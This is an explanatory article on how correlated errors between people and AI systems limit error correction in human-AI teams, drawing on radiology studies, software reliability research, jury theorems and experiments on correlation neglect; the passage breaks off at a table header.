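# Independence of AI advice and error correction in human-AI teams

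## What makes a second opinion independent

A human-AI team is a person and an AI system that both contribute to one decision. Examples include a radiologist who reads scans with detection software and a judge who looks at a computed risk score before setting bail. The usual argument for such teams is that people and machines make different mistakes, so each can catch some of the other's. How many they catch depends on how independent the two opinions are, and "independent" has several meanings that are easy to confuse.

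Suppose a radiologist thinks she sees an opacity, a cloudy patch, on a chest X-ray, and an AI that has processed the same image also reports one. Suppose too that each correctly judges whether there is an opacity on 80% of images. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 64% of images and both wrong on 4%, so when they agree they are right about 94% of the time. If instead the AI is wrong on exactly the images where she is, they always agree and are still right only 80% of the time. The AI's agreement then gives her no reason to be more confident, even though the AI is as accurate as before.

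Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment close to this case. They had 227 professional radiologists judge chest X-rays of past Stanford patients, sometimes with the output of the CheXpert image classifier and sometimes without. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but its errors were not independent of theirs. Among patients who did not have a given condition, radiologists working without the AI still reported a higher probability of it where the AI's probability was higher. Images that misled the AI tended to mislead people too. (The researchers took as the truth the averaged opinion of five chest specialists, because many of these conditions have no definitive test. A mistake that radiologists in general make would therefore count as a correct answer.)

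### Separate data, separate judgement, independent errors

Two advisers have separate data when one has evidence that the other lacks. They have separate judgement when neither learns the other's answer before giving their own. Their errors are independent when knowing that one of them is wrong on a case does not change the chance that the other is wrong too. Agreement has the value it had in the 94% calculation only if errors are independent. An organisation can arrange separate data and separate judgement, usually hoping for independent errors, but neither guarantees them.

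Opinions formed separately may not be independent. Radiologists working without CheXpert either had not seen the AI's answer for that patient or had last seen it at least two weeks earlier, but their errors still correlated with the AI's because both were working from the same image.

Separate data does not guarantee independence either. Suppose an AI has only a patient's X-ray and a doctor has only the patient's notes. An opacity on the X-ray suggests pneumonia, and so does a persistent cough recorded in the notes. But a tumour blocking an airway can cause both. For patients with such a tumour, the AI and the doctor will tend to give the same wrong answer, even though they share no evidence.

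Independent errors don't require separate data. In *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) write that human and machine errors differ because people and models have different information or different abilities to process the same information. People bring beliefs about the physical and social world and can learn a task from a few trials. Models need far more examples but can detect variations too small for a person to notice. The researchers tested each source of difference in a separate experiment. In one, people and an AI estimated house prices, but only the people saw a photograph of the house. In the other, both classified images. In both experiments, the human-AI teams did better than either people or the AI alone.

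### On one case and over all cases

The term "independent errors" is ambiguous, as work on juries shows. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved the first of the results covered in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*. He showed that if jurors are independent and each more likely to be right than wrong, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the jury grows. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, found this conclusion unrealistic because the independence assumption requires that the jurors' votes have no common cause other than the truth. In a courtroom, the evidence they have all heard is also a common cause. Adding jurors can cancel out the separate mistakes each may make in weighing that evidence, but if the evidence points to the wrong man, most of them will still convict him.

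When a radiologist and an AI read the same X-rays, their errors can be independent on each image but correlated across all of them. On a given image, whether the radiologist makes a mistake because she is tired has no bearing on whether the AI gets it wrong. But if half the images are easy and half are hard, each reader might get 95% of the easy ones right and only 65% of the hard ones. Each would then be wrong on 20% of all images, and both would be wrong on 6.25%, where independence would give 4%. Learning that the radiologist is wrong raises the chance that the AI is wrong from 20% to about 31%, because the image is now more likely to be a hard one. This happens even if the two readers don't communicate and have no bias in common.

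Someone who wants to know how much evidence the AI's agreement provides generally needs the figure over all cases, since X-rays aren't labeled by difficulty. A radiologist who can tell that an image is hard may recover part of the loss by trusting agreement less on it. There are also intermediate notions of independence. Agarwal and colleagues, for instance, asked whether the two opinions are independent among patients with the condition and, separately, among patients without it. In *Independent opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) distinguish four notions and argue that which one applies depends on what evidence people share and how they influence one another.

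### Who answers first

The amount of separate judgement in a team depends largely on the order in which the person and the AI answer. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) describes two common arrangements. In the concurrent one, the person receives the case and the AI's recommendation together and then decides, so in effect the AI answers first. In the sequential one, the person answers, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. Alternatively, each can answer without seeing the other's answer, and a fixed rule combines the results.

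When the AI answers first, nobody records what the person would have said alone, so agreement is hard to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that had introduced software to detect blood clots in the lungs. When the software flagged a suspected clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and displayed an alert with a heat map over the suspicious region. Radiologists rejected 30% of these findings in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned that the alerts deserved more trust, or they may have drifted into deferring to them, and the agreement figures are consistent with both explanations.

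An AI that answers first can also make people less independent of one another. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, a 2025 study, the agreement score between readers of the same examination rose from 0.52 to 0.74 with AI assistance. Some of that increase may be due to more readers reaching the correct answer. But a hospital that relies on a second radiologist to check the first should want to know whether both used the same software.

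When the person answers first, their initial answer is a separate judgement and stays on record, but their final answer is not separate because they have seen the AI's by then. Schoeffer and colleagues mention that people who answer first may cling to their initial guess. This drawback is a form of anchoring, in which an earlier opinion, here the person's own, influences a later judgement. Some hospitals bring in the AI even later. In 2024 Topff et al. evaluated software that checked 25,104 chest X-rays after radiologists had signed their reports. It found clinically relevant misses in 0.1% of the X-rays, along with a considerable number of discrepancies.

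When a person and an AI answer without seeing each other's answers, the team's decision depends on the rule for combining them. The rule might count a case as positive if either party does, average their two probabilities, or send only the disagreements to a third judge. The Max Planck Society, in *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses, by people and by AI systems, of more than 2,100 written patient cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than doctors or AI systems alone, which the society attributes to the two making systematically different errors that cancel out.

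### Catching errors and passing them on

In a human-AI team, the AI's answer can lead the person to fix a mistake, and the person can override a mistake by the AI. There are usually mistakes of both kinds to correct. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a 2025 study from Singapore, reports who was right when a radiologist and an AI disagreed about a mammogram. The AI was right on 174 of 319 disputed readings against senior consultants and on 560 of 838 against junior residents. Always siding with the AI would have given more correct readings than always siding with the person, but it would have discarded 145 correct readings by consultants and 278 by residents.

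Disagreement alone is not enough, however. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (2026) compares AI output with radiologists' reports on 650 chest scans. The two differed somewhere in 84% of the scans, and the specialist who reviewed the differences agreed with the original report in all but two. That AI erred on different cases from the radiologists, and caught next to nothing. (The reviewer was also a radiologist and may share the blind spots of colleagues, so two could be an undercount.)

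Errors that both parties make are harder to count, because they produce agreement, and agreement rarely prompts anyone to look again. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (2026) covers 3,902 brain scans. The AI programs flagged 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed. A second radiologist found 16 of those, so the gain over an ordinary human second opinion was 8. But only the 385 scans on which some person or program had given reason for doubt went to adjudication, so any bleed that everyone missed would be among the other 3,517 and would not have been counted.

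Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system, or to overlook what it does not flag, despite evidence against it. It is one of several causes of overreliance, since a careful person can also accept wrong advice on a hard case. Agarwal and colleagues use the term more narrowly, to mean giving the AI's information too much weight relative to one's own. On average, the radiologists they studied gave the AI's information too little weight.

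How often someone accepts advice is a poor measure of how well they use it. Schoeffer and colleagues consider an AI that is right on 7 of 10 yes-or-no decisions and a person who accepts 7 of its recommendations and overrides 3. The team gets all 10 right if the overrides fall on the AI's 3 mistakes, but only 4 if they all fall on correct recommendations. A person who picks the 3 overrides at random will average 5.8, which is worse than the 7 they would get by accepting every recommendation.

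A human-AI team succeeds when it is more accurate than either the human or the AI alone, a result called complementarity. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) writes this as a condition on losses, which are measures of total error. The team's loss must be lower than both the human's and the AI's. The paper also points out two limits. One can check the condition only once the truth is known, so a doctor cannot use it to decide whom to believe about the current patient. The condition is also purely relative, so two poor judges can meet it if together they are slightly more accurate than the better of them alone.

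### Why teams so often fall short

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* that complementarity was not common, though one would expect it to be if people and AI systems err on partly different cases. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Human-AI teams did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

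The average combines two opposite results. When the human was better alone, teams beat both members, by 0.46. When the AI was better, teams fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss one set of experiments that used the same design for several tasks. In classifying birds, people scored 81% alone, the AI 73% and the team 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the team 69%. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but they did not test it in the meta-analysis.

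Later work has mostly confirmed the shortfall. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect and code 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier set. Human-AI teams again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again fell short of the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experimenters measured the AI by itself, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the outlying experiments. The two meta-analyses' confidence intervals overlap a good deal, so they don't show that the shortfall is growing, but it has persisted even with much more capable AI.

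Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 result and found that only 10 had conditions in which participants learned whether their answers were right. Results favoured complementarity when participants got this feedback (+0.12) but not when they didn't (−0.17), though neither figure was clearly different from zero and no experiment had deliberately varied feedback. If they are right, the typical participant had little chance to learn when to follow the AI.

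In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Very few were teams in which the person and the AI answer without seeing each other's answers and a fixed rule combines them. Berger and colleagues note that gains over either party are well documented for such teams. The shortfall may therefore arise because people cannot tell which answer to keep, rather than because human and AI errors coincide.

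Agarwal and colleagues could separate these two explanations for chest X-rays. On an accuracy scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the AI alone scored 0.85. A statistical combination of its output with the radiologists' unaided answers scored 0.88, so their errors differed enough for a modest gain. Radiologists who saw the AI's output closed about 18% of the gap between their estimates and the AI's, but on average became no more accurate.

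## How correlated errors limit what a second opinion can catch

Suppose again that a radiologist and an AI are each wrong on 20% of images. How many of her errors the AI could catch depends on how often both are wrong at once. To work this out, score each of them 1 on an image they get wrong and 0 on an image they get right. The product of the two scores is 1 only where both are wrong, so its average over all images is the joint error rate. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Rearranging that definition gives:

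P(both wrong) = P(human wrong) × P(AI wrong) + covariance of their errors

This holds however the two reached their answers. If their errors are independent, the covariance is zero, which leaves the 4% calculated earlier.

Researchers usually report the error correlation, which is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations of the two sets of scores. For someone who is wrong on a share *p* of cases, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), or 0.4 when *p* is 20%, so the covariance here is 0.16 times the correlation. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured a correlation of 0.41 between human and AI errors and 0.60 between the errors of two AI models.

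| Error correlation | Both wrong | AI right, among the human's errors | Accuracy when the two agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 80% | 94% |
| 0.41 | 10.6% | 47% | 87% |
| 0.60 | 13.6% | 32% | 84% |

The AI is right on 80% of images in every row. What changes is how often it is right when she is wrong, and that falls from 80% to 47% to 32%. (The last column assumes a yes-or-no question. With more possible answers, two parties can both be wrong and still disagree, which at least gives someone a reason to look again.)

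These figures are also ceilings. Even if the team sends every disagreement to a tiebreaker who is never wrong, it still gets 10.6% of images wrong at a correlation of 0.41, because there is no disagreement on those images.

A correlation between errors is hard to interpret without the error rates, which limit the values it can take. If the radiologist is wrong on 20% of images and the AI on 5%, the correlation cannot exceed 0.46. At that value, the radiologist is also wrong on every image the AI gets wrong, so she can't catch any of its errors. The AI is still right on three quarters of the images she gets wrong. If both are wrong on 20% of images, the correlation cannot fall below −0.25, which it reaches when they are never wrong on the same image.

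### Dependence without contact

Much of the theory of joint errors comes from engineers who wanted reliable software. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several people or teams separately write the same program, and the system uses the majority output. If two programs each fail once in a thousand uses and their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million. Extra versions used to be expensive to write, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that AI has made them cheap enough that people are experimenting with the method again.

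Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to the same specification, for a simple anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The experimenters told them not to discuss the work and accepted a program only once it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on the same million test cases. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. If the failures had been independent, the individual failure rates would have led to about 126 cases on which two or more programs failed. There were 1,255, about 100 standard deviations more than expected, and on two of those cases eight programs failed.

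The programmers had made some of the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does at the limited precision the system used. Others made a mistake in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. The points do if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but these programmers covered only one of the two possibilities. This made one program fail on 231 test cases and another on 37, and the first also failed on all 37. In a preliminary analysis, every common fault appeared in programs from both universities, so a shared teacher can't be the cause.

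*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answers some advocates of N-version programming who had attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson had originally written that their result, from one small application, did not show that the method fails, only that it may be less reliable than independence predicts. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, add that in the same data, groups of three programs deciding by majority were on average ten times as reliable as single programs, though some groups were considerably worse than some single programs.

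Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown why separate work is not enough. They define what later authors call the difficulty of a case as the share of all the programmers one might have hired whose program would fail on it. Pick two programmers at random and keep them apart. On any given case, the chance that both programs fail is the difficulty squared. Over all cases, it is the average of the squared difficulty, which equals the square of the average difficulty plus its variance:

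P(both fail) = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The variance in difficulty is never negative, and it is zero only if every case is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee compare the situation to tossing two similar coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails on 26% of tosses rather than the 25% expected if the tosses were independent.

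The same formula gives the 6.25% in the earlier example of easy and hard X-rays. The error rates of 5% and 35% are each 15 percentage points from their average, so the variance is 0.15² = 2.25%, which is added to the 4% expected under independence. The error correlation is then only 0.14. To produce 0.41, difficulty has to vary much more, as it would if, for instance, both readers were always right on 62% of images and each were wrong on 53% of the others. "Difficult" here means that people tend to get the case wrong, so an image that looks easy but misleads nearly everyone counts as difficult.

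Errors can be strongly correlated even when accuracy is high. In a worked example from Littlewood and colleagues, 99% of demands never make any program fail, and a program picked at random fails on 0.58% of all demands. If failures were independent, two such programs would both fail on about 0.003% of demands. Instead, they both fail on 0.37%, because almost all the failures occur on the same few demands. The second program therefore catches only 36% of the first one's failures. An excellent doctor and an excellent AI could be poor checks on each other for the same reason.

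Eckhardt and Lee's model gives each case a single difficulty because it draws both programmers from the same population. A person and an AI are less alike than that. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allow programmers to use different methods, so a case may be difficult for one method and easy for the other. The probability that both fail is then the product of their failure rates plus the covariance of the two difficulties, which can be negative. Suppose the AI is wrong on only 5% of the images where the radiologist is wrong 35% of the time, and vice versa. Both are then wrong on 1.75% of images, and the AI is right on 91% of her errors. This model is more useful for a human-AI team because it separates the AI's overall accuracy from its accuracy on the cases people find difficult.

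### A mammogram reader and her software

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) applies these ideas to a radiologist who reads mammograms with software that marks features for her to examine. She then decides whether to call the patient back for more tests. The model covers only patients who have cancer, so every failure is a missed cancer.

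Their first model follows the procedure the software was meant for. The reader examines the films alone, then looks at the software's marks, and gives anything it has marked the same attention as what she noticed herself. Reader and software thus detect features in parallel, and a feature goes unexamined only if both miss it. Deciding whether the feature is a sign of cancer is up to the reader alone:

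P(missed cancer) = P(both overlook it) + P(at least one notices it, but the reader misjudges it)

Suppose the software overlooks 10% of cancers, the reader overlooks 20%, and she misjudges 10% of the cancers she examines. If these failures are independent, the software and the reader both overlook the same 2% of cancers, she misjudges a tenth of the remaining 98%, and the team misses 11.8% in total. If the software tends to overlook the same cancers she does, the share they both overlook rises above 2% by the covariance between their oversights.

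Strigini and colleagues gave up this model because they could neither measure its parts nor rely on its assumptions. Noticing a feature and judging it may not be separate steps in a reader's mind, and an observer can't tell where one ends and the other begins. Figures for readers working without the software may not apply to readers who have it. A reader may judge a feature differently depending on whether she or the software spotted it. And even if she is told to look at the films before using the software, nothing may ensure that she does.

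In the model they put in its place, the reader receives the films and the marks together. They call it sequential because the software works before she does, though it is the arrangement that Schoeffer and colleagues call concurrent. The model makes no assumption about how the marks affect her:

P(missed cancer) = P(software succeeds) × P(reader fails, given that it succeeds) + P(software fails) × P(reader fails, given that it fails)

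The calculation is done separately for each class of cases and then weighted by how common the class is. Strigini and colleagues illustrate it with invented but, they say, realistic figures:

| | Share of cases in the clinic | Software fails | Reader fails when software succeeds | Reader fails when software fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 7% | 14% | 18% |
| Difficult | 10% | 41% | 40% | 90% |

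With these figures, the team misses 18.9% of cancers. In a trial where 20% of the cases were difficult, it would miss 23.5%, so the trial result would need adjusting before it could be applied to the clinic. Suppose the developers could cut the software's failures by 90%, but only for one class of cases. Improving it on the easy cases, which are nine times as common, would reduce missed cancers to 18.7%, while improving it on the difficult ones would reduce them to 17.1%. On easy cases, the reader fails 14% of the time when the software succeeds and 18% when it fails, so better software hardly helps. On difficult cases, the reader's failure rate is 50 percentage points higher when the software fails.

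Even with perfect software, the team would miss 16.6% of cancers, because the reader sometimes fails when the software's marks are right. Developers who relied on averages would also underestimate the team's failure rate. They would multiply the software's average failure rate by the average increase in the reader's failure rate associated with software failure, add 16.6%, and predict that the team misses 17.5% of cancers. This is 1.4 points too low because it leaves out the covariance between the two quantities. The software fails most on the cases where its failure goes with the largest increase in the reader's failure rate.

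The gap could appear even if the reader ignored every mark the software made, so it does not necessarily reflect the software's influence. Strigini and colleagues warn that a class may itself mix easier cases, on which the reader and the software both tend to succeed, with harder ones, on which both tend to fail. The gap may also change after an upgrade, since readers who notice that the software has improved may become less attentive.

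### What several correlated judges are worth

Adding more advisers does less than one might hope. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. If *n* judges are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have the same correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is:

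*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The formula follows from the fact that averaging *n* independent estimates divides the error variance by *n*. Correlation between the errors reduces this divisor to the number above. A person and an AI whose errors correlate at 0.41 are worth 1.42 independent judges, and two AI models whose errors correlate at 0.60 are worth 1.25.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine AI models from seven developers. Each model looked at 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

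The majority vote of the nine-model panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. In a simulation where the models voted independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. All nine models agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them, compared with the 99.99% that independence would give. Unanimity was still a good sign, but it did not make an answer nearly certain, since about one unanimous answer in eleven was wrong.

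Kohli's simulation also allowed for some items being harder than others, which he measured by how much the 100 people disagreed. Differences in difficulty explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall, or 13.5% with a finer scale. Apparently, the models were mostly misled by something other than what divided people. This is mildly encouraging for teams that pair a model with a person, though it doesn't measure how often the two err together.

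A larger panel does worse on cases that mislead most of the judges. Eckhardt and Lee give an example in which 60% of programs fail on certain inputs. The more programs vote on such an input, the more likely the majority is to be wrong.

### Two flags for a rare condition

Independence matters most when the condition is rare. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. Among 100,000 patients, 100 have the disease, and the doctor flags 70 of them along with 999 healthy people. A patient she flags therefore has only a 6.5% chance of being ill. The same is true of a patient the AI flags.

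If the two are independent among the ill and among the healthy, both flag 49 ill patients and only about 10 healthy ones, so a patient with two flags has an 83.1% chance of being ill. Amin and colleagues point out that if doctors treat only when they are fairly confident, either flag alone is of little use because it wouldn't lead to treatment. The AI's flag can therefore be far more useful to a doctor who has her own opinion than it is by itself. They contrast this with an AI that mainly summarises an X-ray the expert has already read, which may help a novice but adds almost nothing to what the expert knows.

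But the 83.1% falls sharply if the errors are even slightly correlated. Independent false alarms almost never coincide, so a small correlation multiplies the number that do. With a correlation of just 0.05 within each group, about 59 healthy people get two flags instead of 10, and the chance that a patient with two flags is ill drops to about 46%. At 0.41 it is about 12%, less than twice the chance after a single flag. A hospital that screens for something rare should therefore want to know how often the two both flag the same healthy person, which their accuracy figures don't show.

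### When the AI's quality is unknown

So far the error rates and the correlation have been known, but often they aren't. A scientist can, with little effort, ask an AI to forecast the results of hundreds of experiments and compare its forecasts with her own, but she has to run the experiments to find out how accurate the forecasts are. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when someone in her position can be sure that using the AI will give better results on average than ignoring it.

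A forecaster can use an AI's forecasts to reduce her expected squared error if two conditions hold. The AI's forecasts must be positively related to the truth, by at least some minimum amount that she is willing to assume, and its errors must be uncorrelated or negatively correlated with hers. She works out what forecast to expect from the AI given her own, then moves her forecast by a small multiple of the difference between the AI's actual forecast and the expected one. If she sets the multiple using the assumed minimum, her expected squared error falls no matter how far the AI exceeds that minimum.

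To see why the sign of the correlation matters, suppose a forecaster predicts 10 and the AI's answer is higher than she expected. Her 10 is the truth plus her error. The AI's high answer suggests that the truth is higher than she thought. If their errors are negatively correlated, it also suggests that her error was on the low side, which again means the truth is higher. If their errors are positively correlated, it also suggests that her error was on the high side, which means the truth is lower. In that case the two inferences conflict, and she can't tell which is stronger without knowing how closely the AI's answers track the truth.

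A person can sometimes gain safely from an AI's advice even when her errors and the AI's are positively correlated. Byun and Wilder prove that a safe gain exists exactly when the covariance of the errors is less than the AI's minimum covariance with the truth multiplied by the share of the variance in her own forecasts that is error. If the minimum covariance is 0.5 and half the variance in her forecasts is error, the error covariance must be below 0.25. If only a fifth is error, it must be below 0.1. The better her forecasts are, the less shared error she can tolerate, so under positive correlation an AI of unknown quality is safe mainly for people whose own judgement is poor. If she knew the AI's quality, she could gain from any useful information that her own forecast lacked, whatever the sign of the correlation.

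Byun and Wilder extend the result to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to fund a project, and to errors that don't follow a normal distribution. For funding decisions, their rule overturns the person's own choice only where even a pessimistic estimate favours it. The guarantee holds only on average over many cases, so the AI can still make her worse off in a particular one. It also holds only relative to working alone. If the AI is much better than she is, she would do better still by adopting its forecasts, but she has no way of knowing whether it is.

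## Separate data sources and the double counting of shared evidence

A person and an AI often make the same mistakes because they rely on some of the same evidence. Amin and colleagues modeled the evidence as a large pool of cues about some unknown quantity, such as how far a disease has progressed. Each cue equals the true value plus a random error that is unrelated to the errors in other cues. The person and the AI each have some of the cues and estimate the quantity by averaging the ones they have.

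The overlap coefficient, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. If an AI has ten cues and a doctor has five of them, λ is 0.5, however many other cues she has. A cue need not be a separate test or document. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) adapt the model to yes-or-no decisions and give the example of a physics question. The cues include the relevant principles, informative features of the answer options and patterns from similar problems, so two people who read the same question can have different cues. Similarly, if an AI picks up a faint texture on an X-ray that the radiologist misses, it has a cue that she lacks, although both have the image.

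The model measures the quality of an estimate by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its error. Someone with twice as many cues has twice the precision. To find out what the AI's advice adds, Amin and colleagues split it into a part that one could predict from the person's own estimate and a new part whose error is unrelated to hers. If *a* is the AI's precision and *h* is the person's:

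precision of the new information = (1 − λ)² / (1/*a* − λ²/*h*)

When the two are equally good, this simplifies to *a* × (1 − λ)/(1 + λ). The new information equals the AI's own precision if there is no overlap, one third of it if the overlap is 0.5, and about 5% of it if the overlap is 0.9. Clemen and Winkler's formula gives the same answer. For equally good parties in this model, the error correlation equals the overlap. Two judges whose errors correlate at 0.5 are as informative as 1.33 independent judges, so the second adds as much as a third of an independent judge.

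An AI with half its cues new to the doctor is worth only a third of its precision, because she receives a single number that mixes new and old cues and can't fully separate them. If the AI listed the new cues, it would be worth half. Suppose she and the AI have ten cues each and share five. The AI's average leaves her as well informed as someone with 13.3 cues, compared with 15 if it listed its five new ones.

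The overlap coefficient λ can be low even when the person has nothing to contribute. If an AI has 100 cues that include all ten of the doctor's, λ is only 0.1 and most of the advice is new to her, but even a perfect team would be no more accurate than the AI alone.

### What reduces overlap

In the model, a more capable AI has more cues but overlaps with its user just as much, as long as it draws its cues at random from the same pool. Suppose the AI could use 1,000 cues, of which a doctor has 600. If it uses 100 of them, she will also have about 60 of those, and if it uses 500, she will have about 300. The overlap is about 0.6 either way. The better AI offers her more new information (about 200 cues instead of 40), but it also repeats proportionally more of what she already has.

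Overlap falls if the AI gains access to a new sensor or new records. If the hospital gives it genetic test results that add 200 cues the doctor never sees, she now has 600 of 1,200 accessible cues, and the overlap drops to 0.5. It rises again if she starts to read the genetic results herself. (Real AI systems don't sample cues at random, and developers can also lower the overlap by training an AI to supply what people lack.)

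The United States looks for agreement between two physically different kinds of sensor before it treats a warning of missile attack as confirmed. This practice is called dual phenomenology. Satellites detect infrared radiation from a missile's exhaust, and ground-based radars detect radio waves that bounce off the missile. Either kind can give a false alarm, but the same thing rarely triggers both. In October 1960, radar echoes from the rising Moon set off a warning at a new American radar station in Greenland. A second radar of the same design might have picked up the Moon too, but there was no exhaust for an infrared satellite to detect. In September 1983, Soviet satellites registered sunlight reflected off clouds as missile launches. Sunlight gives no radar echo, so it would not have triggered the same false alarm on radar.

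The sources also have to reach the decision-maker separately, because a fault in a computer that relays two sensors' reports can corrupt both. In November 1979, data simulating a Soviet attack got into the live computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, and appeared on warning displays as if it were real. Officers ruled out an attack by checking with the satellite and radar stations directly.

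### Why people count shared evidence twice

Correlation neglect means treating two sources as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence, which counts the shared evidence twice. A person who knew exactly which evidence she and an AI both relied on could correct for the overlap.

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, studied the mistake in a laboratory, where they could make the overlap explicit. Participants, mostly students at the University of Bonn, estimated the number of items in an imaginary container and earned more for accurate answers. Four computers, A to D, produced equally reliable estimates. One group saw all four estimates, while the other saw A's estimate and the averages of A with B, A with C, and A with D. The second group could work out the four original estimates with simple arithmetic, so both groups had the same information.

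In one round, the container held 10 items and the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0. The correct answer given this information was the average of the four, 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, and anyone who averaged those would get 9.88, because A's high estimate of 12 is in all of them. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. In nine of the ten rounds, the groups differed significantly in the direction that double counting predicts. In the basic version of the experiment, the mistake cost members of the second group about €2.70 each, almost half of what participants typically earned for accuracy.

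Participants had read detailed instructions, seen a diagram of which computer's estimate went where, and passed a test in which they calculated the averages themselves. When Enke and Zimmermann tripled the payments, participants spent longer on the task but double-counted just as much. Most corrected for the overlap either almost completely or hardly at all, and those with better school grades and intelligence test scores tended to correct more.

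People seem to have trouble noticing the problem. Enke and Zimmermann score each person from 0 (corrects fully for the overlap) to 1 (ignores it). The median was 0.68 in the basic version and 0.00 in a version with only two computers and one average. Raising the number of intermediaries (the programs that report to participants on the computers' estimates) from one to three in the two-computer version didn't make the arithmetic harder, but the median rose to 0.25. When people saw both the overlapping and the separate versions of the task, the vast majority got it right. The size of the effect is less certain than its existence, since the median was only 0.24 in a near-repeat of the basic version where participants had unlimited time to read the instructions.

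However, people sometimes give overlapping sources too little weight. In *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation*, Hossain and Okui (2019) found that participants overvalued moderately or strongly correlated sources but undervalued weakly correlated ones. They showed that correlation neglect alone would always lead people to overvalue correlated sources, but that people who also overestimate each source's precision need not do so.

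Users of an AI rarely get a diagram like the one in Bonn. A doctor may not know whether the AI has read the laboratory results, and if it has, she can't easily tell how much they influenced its answer.

### When the team, the person or the AI does best

Advice can contain new information and still make someone less accurate. Amin and colleagues prove that, for squared error and several other common measures of error, the effect of advice is the difference between two quantities:

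benefit of advice = value of the new information − cost of misusing it

The value of advice is how much a person's average error would fall if she used it perfectly. Imperfect use adds error, by an amount that depends on how far her actual answers are from the ones she would have given with perfect use. If she uses advice perfectly, it therefore never makes her worse off on average.

They then apply this to someone who knows how precise she and the AI are but believes that their errors are independent. Let *p* be the precision of what anyone would know beforehand, such as how common a disease is, and let *T* be *p* + *h* + *a*. Her expected squared error is:

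1/*T* + 2λ*a*/*T*²

The first term is the error she would have if the sources were independent. The second is the error that overlap adds, through both the lack of new information and the double counting. The table below assumes that *p*, *h* and *a* are equal, and gives each quantity as a rounded percentage of her error without advice.

| Overlap | Value of new information | Cost of double counting | Benefit of advice |
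|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 0% | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 14.3% | 3.2% | 11.1% |
| 0.9 | 2.6% | 9.2% | −6.7% |

At an overlap of 0.9, advice from an AI exactly as good as she is raises her error by almost 7% compared with not seeing it, even though the advice contains a little information she didn't have.

Whether the team, the person alone or the AI alone does best depends on the overlap and on how good the AI is. The next table uses three overlaps that Amin and colleagues plot and gives the AI's precision as a multiple of the person's. It again assumes that the background knowledge is as precise as the person's own estimate.

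| Overlap | Person alone does best | Team does best | AI alone does best |
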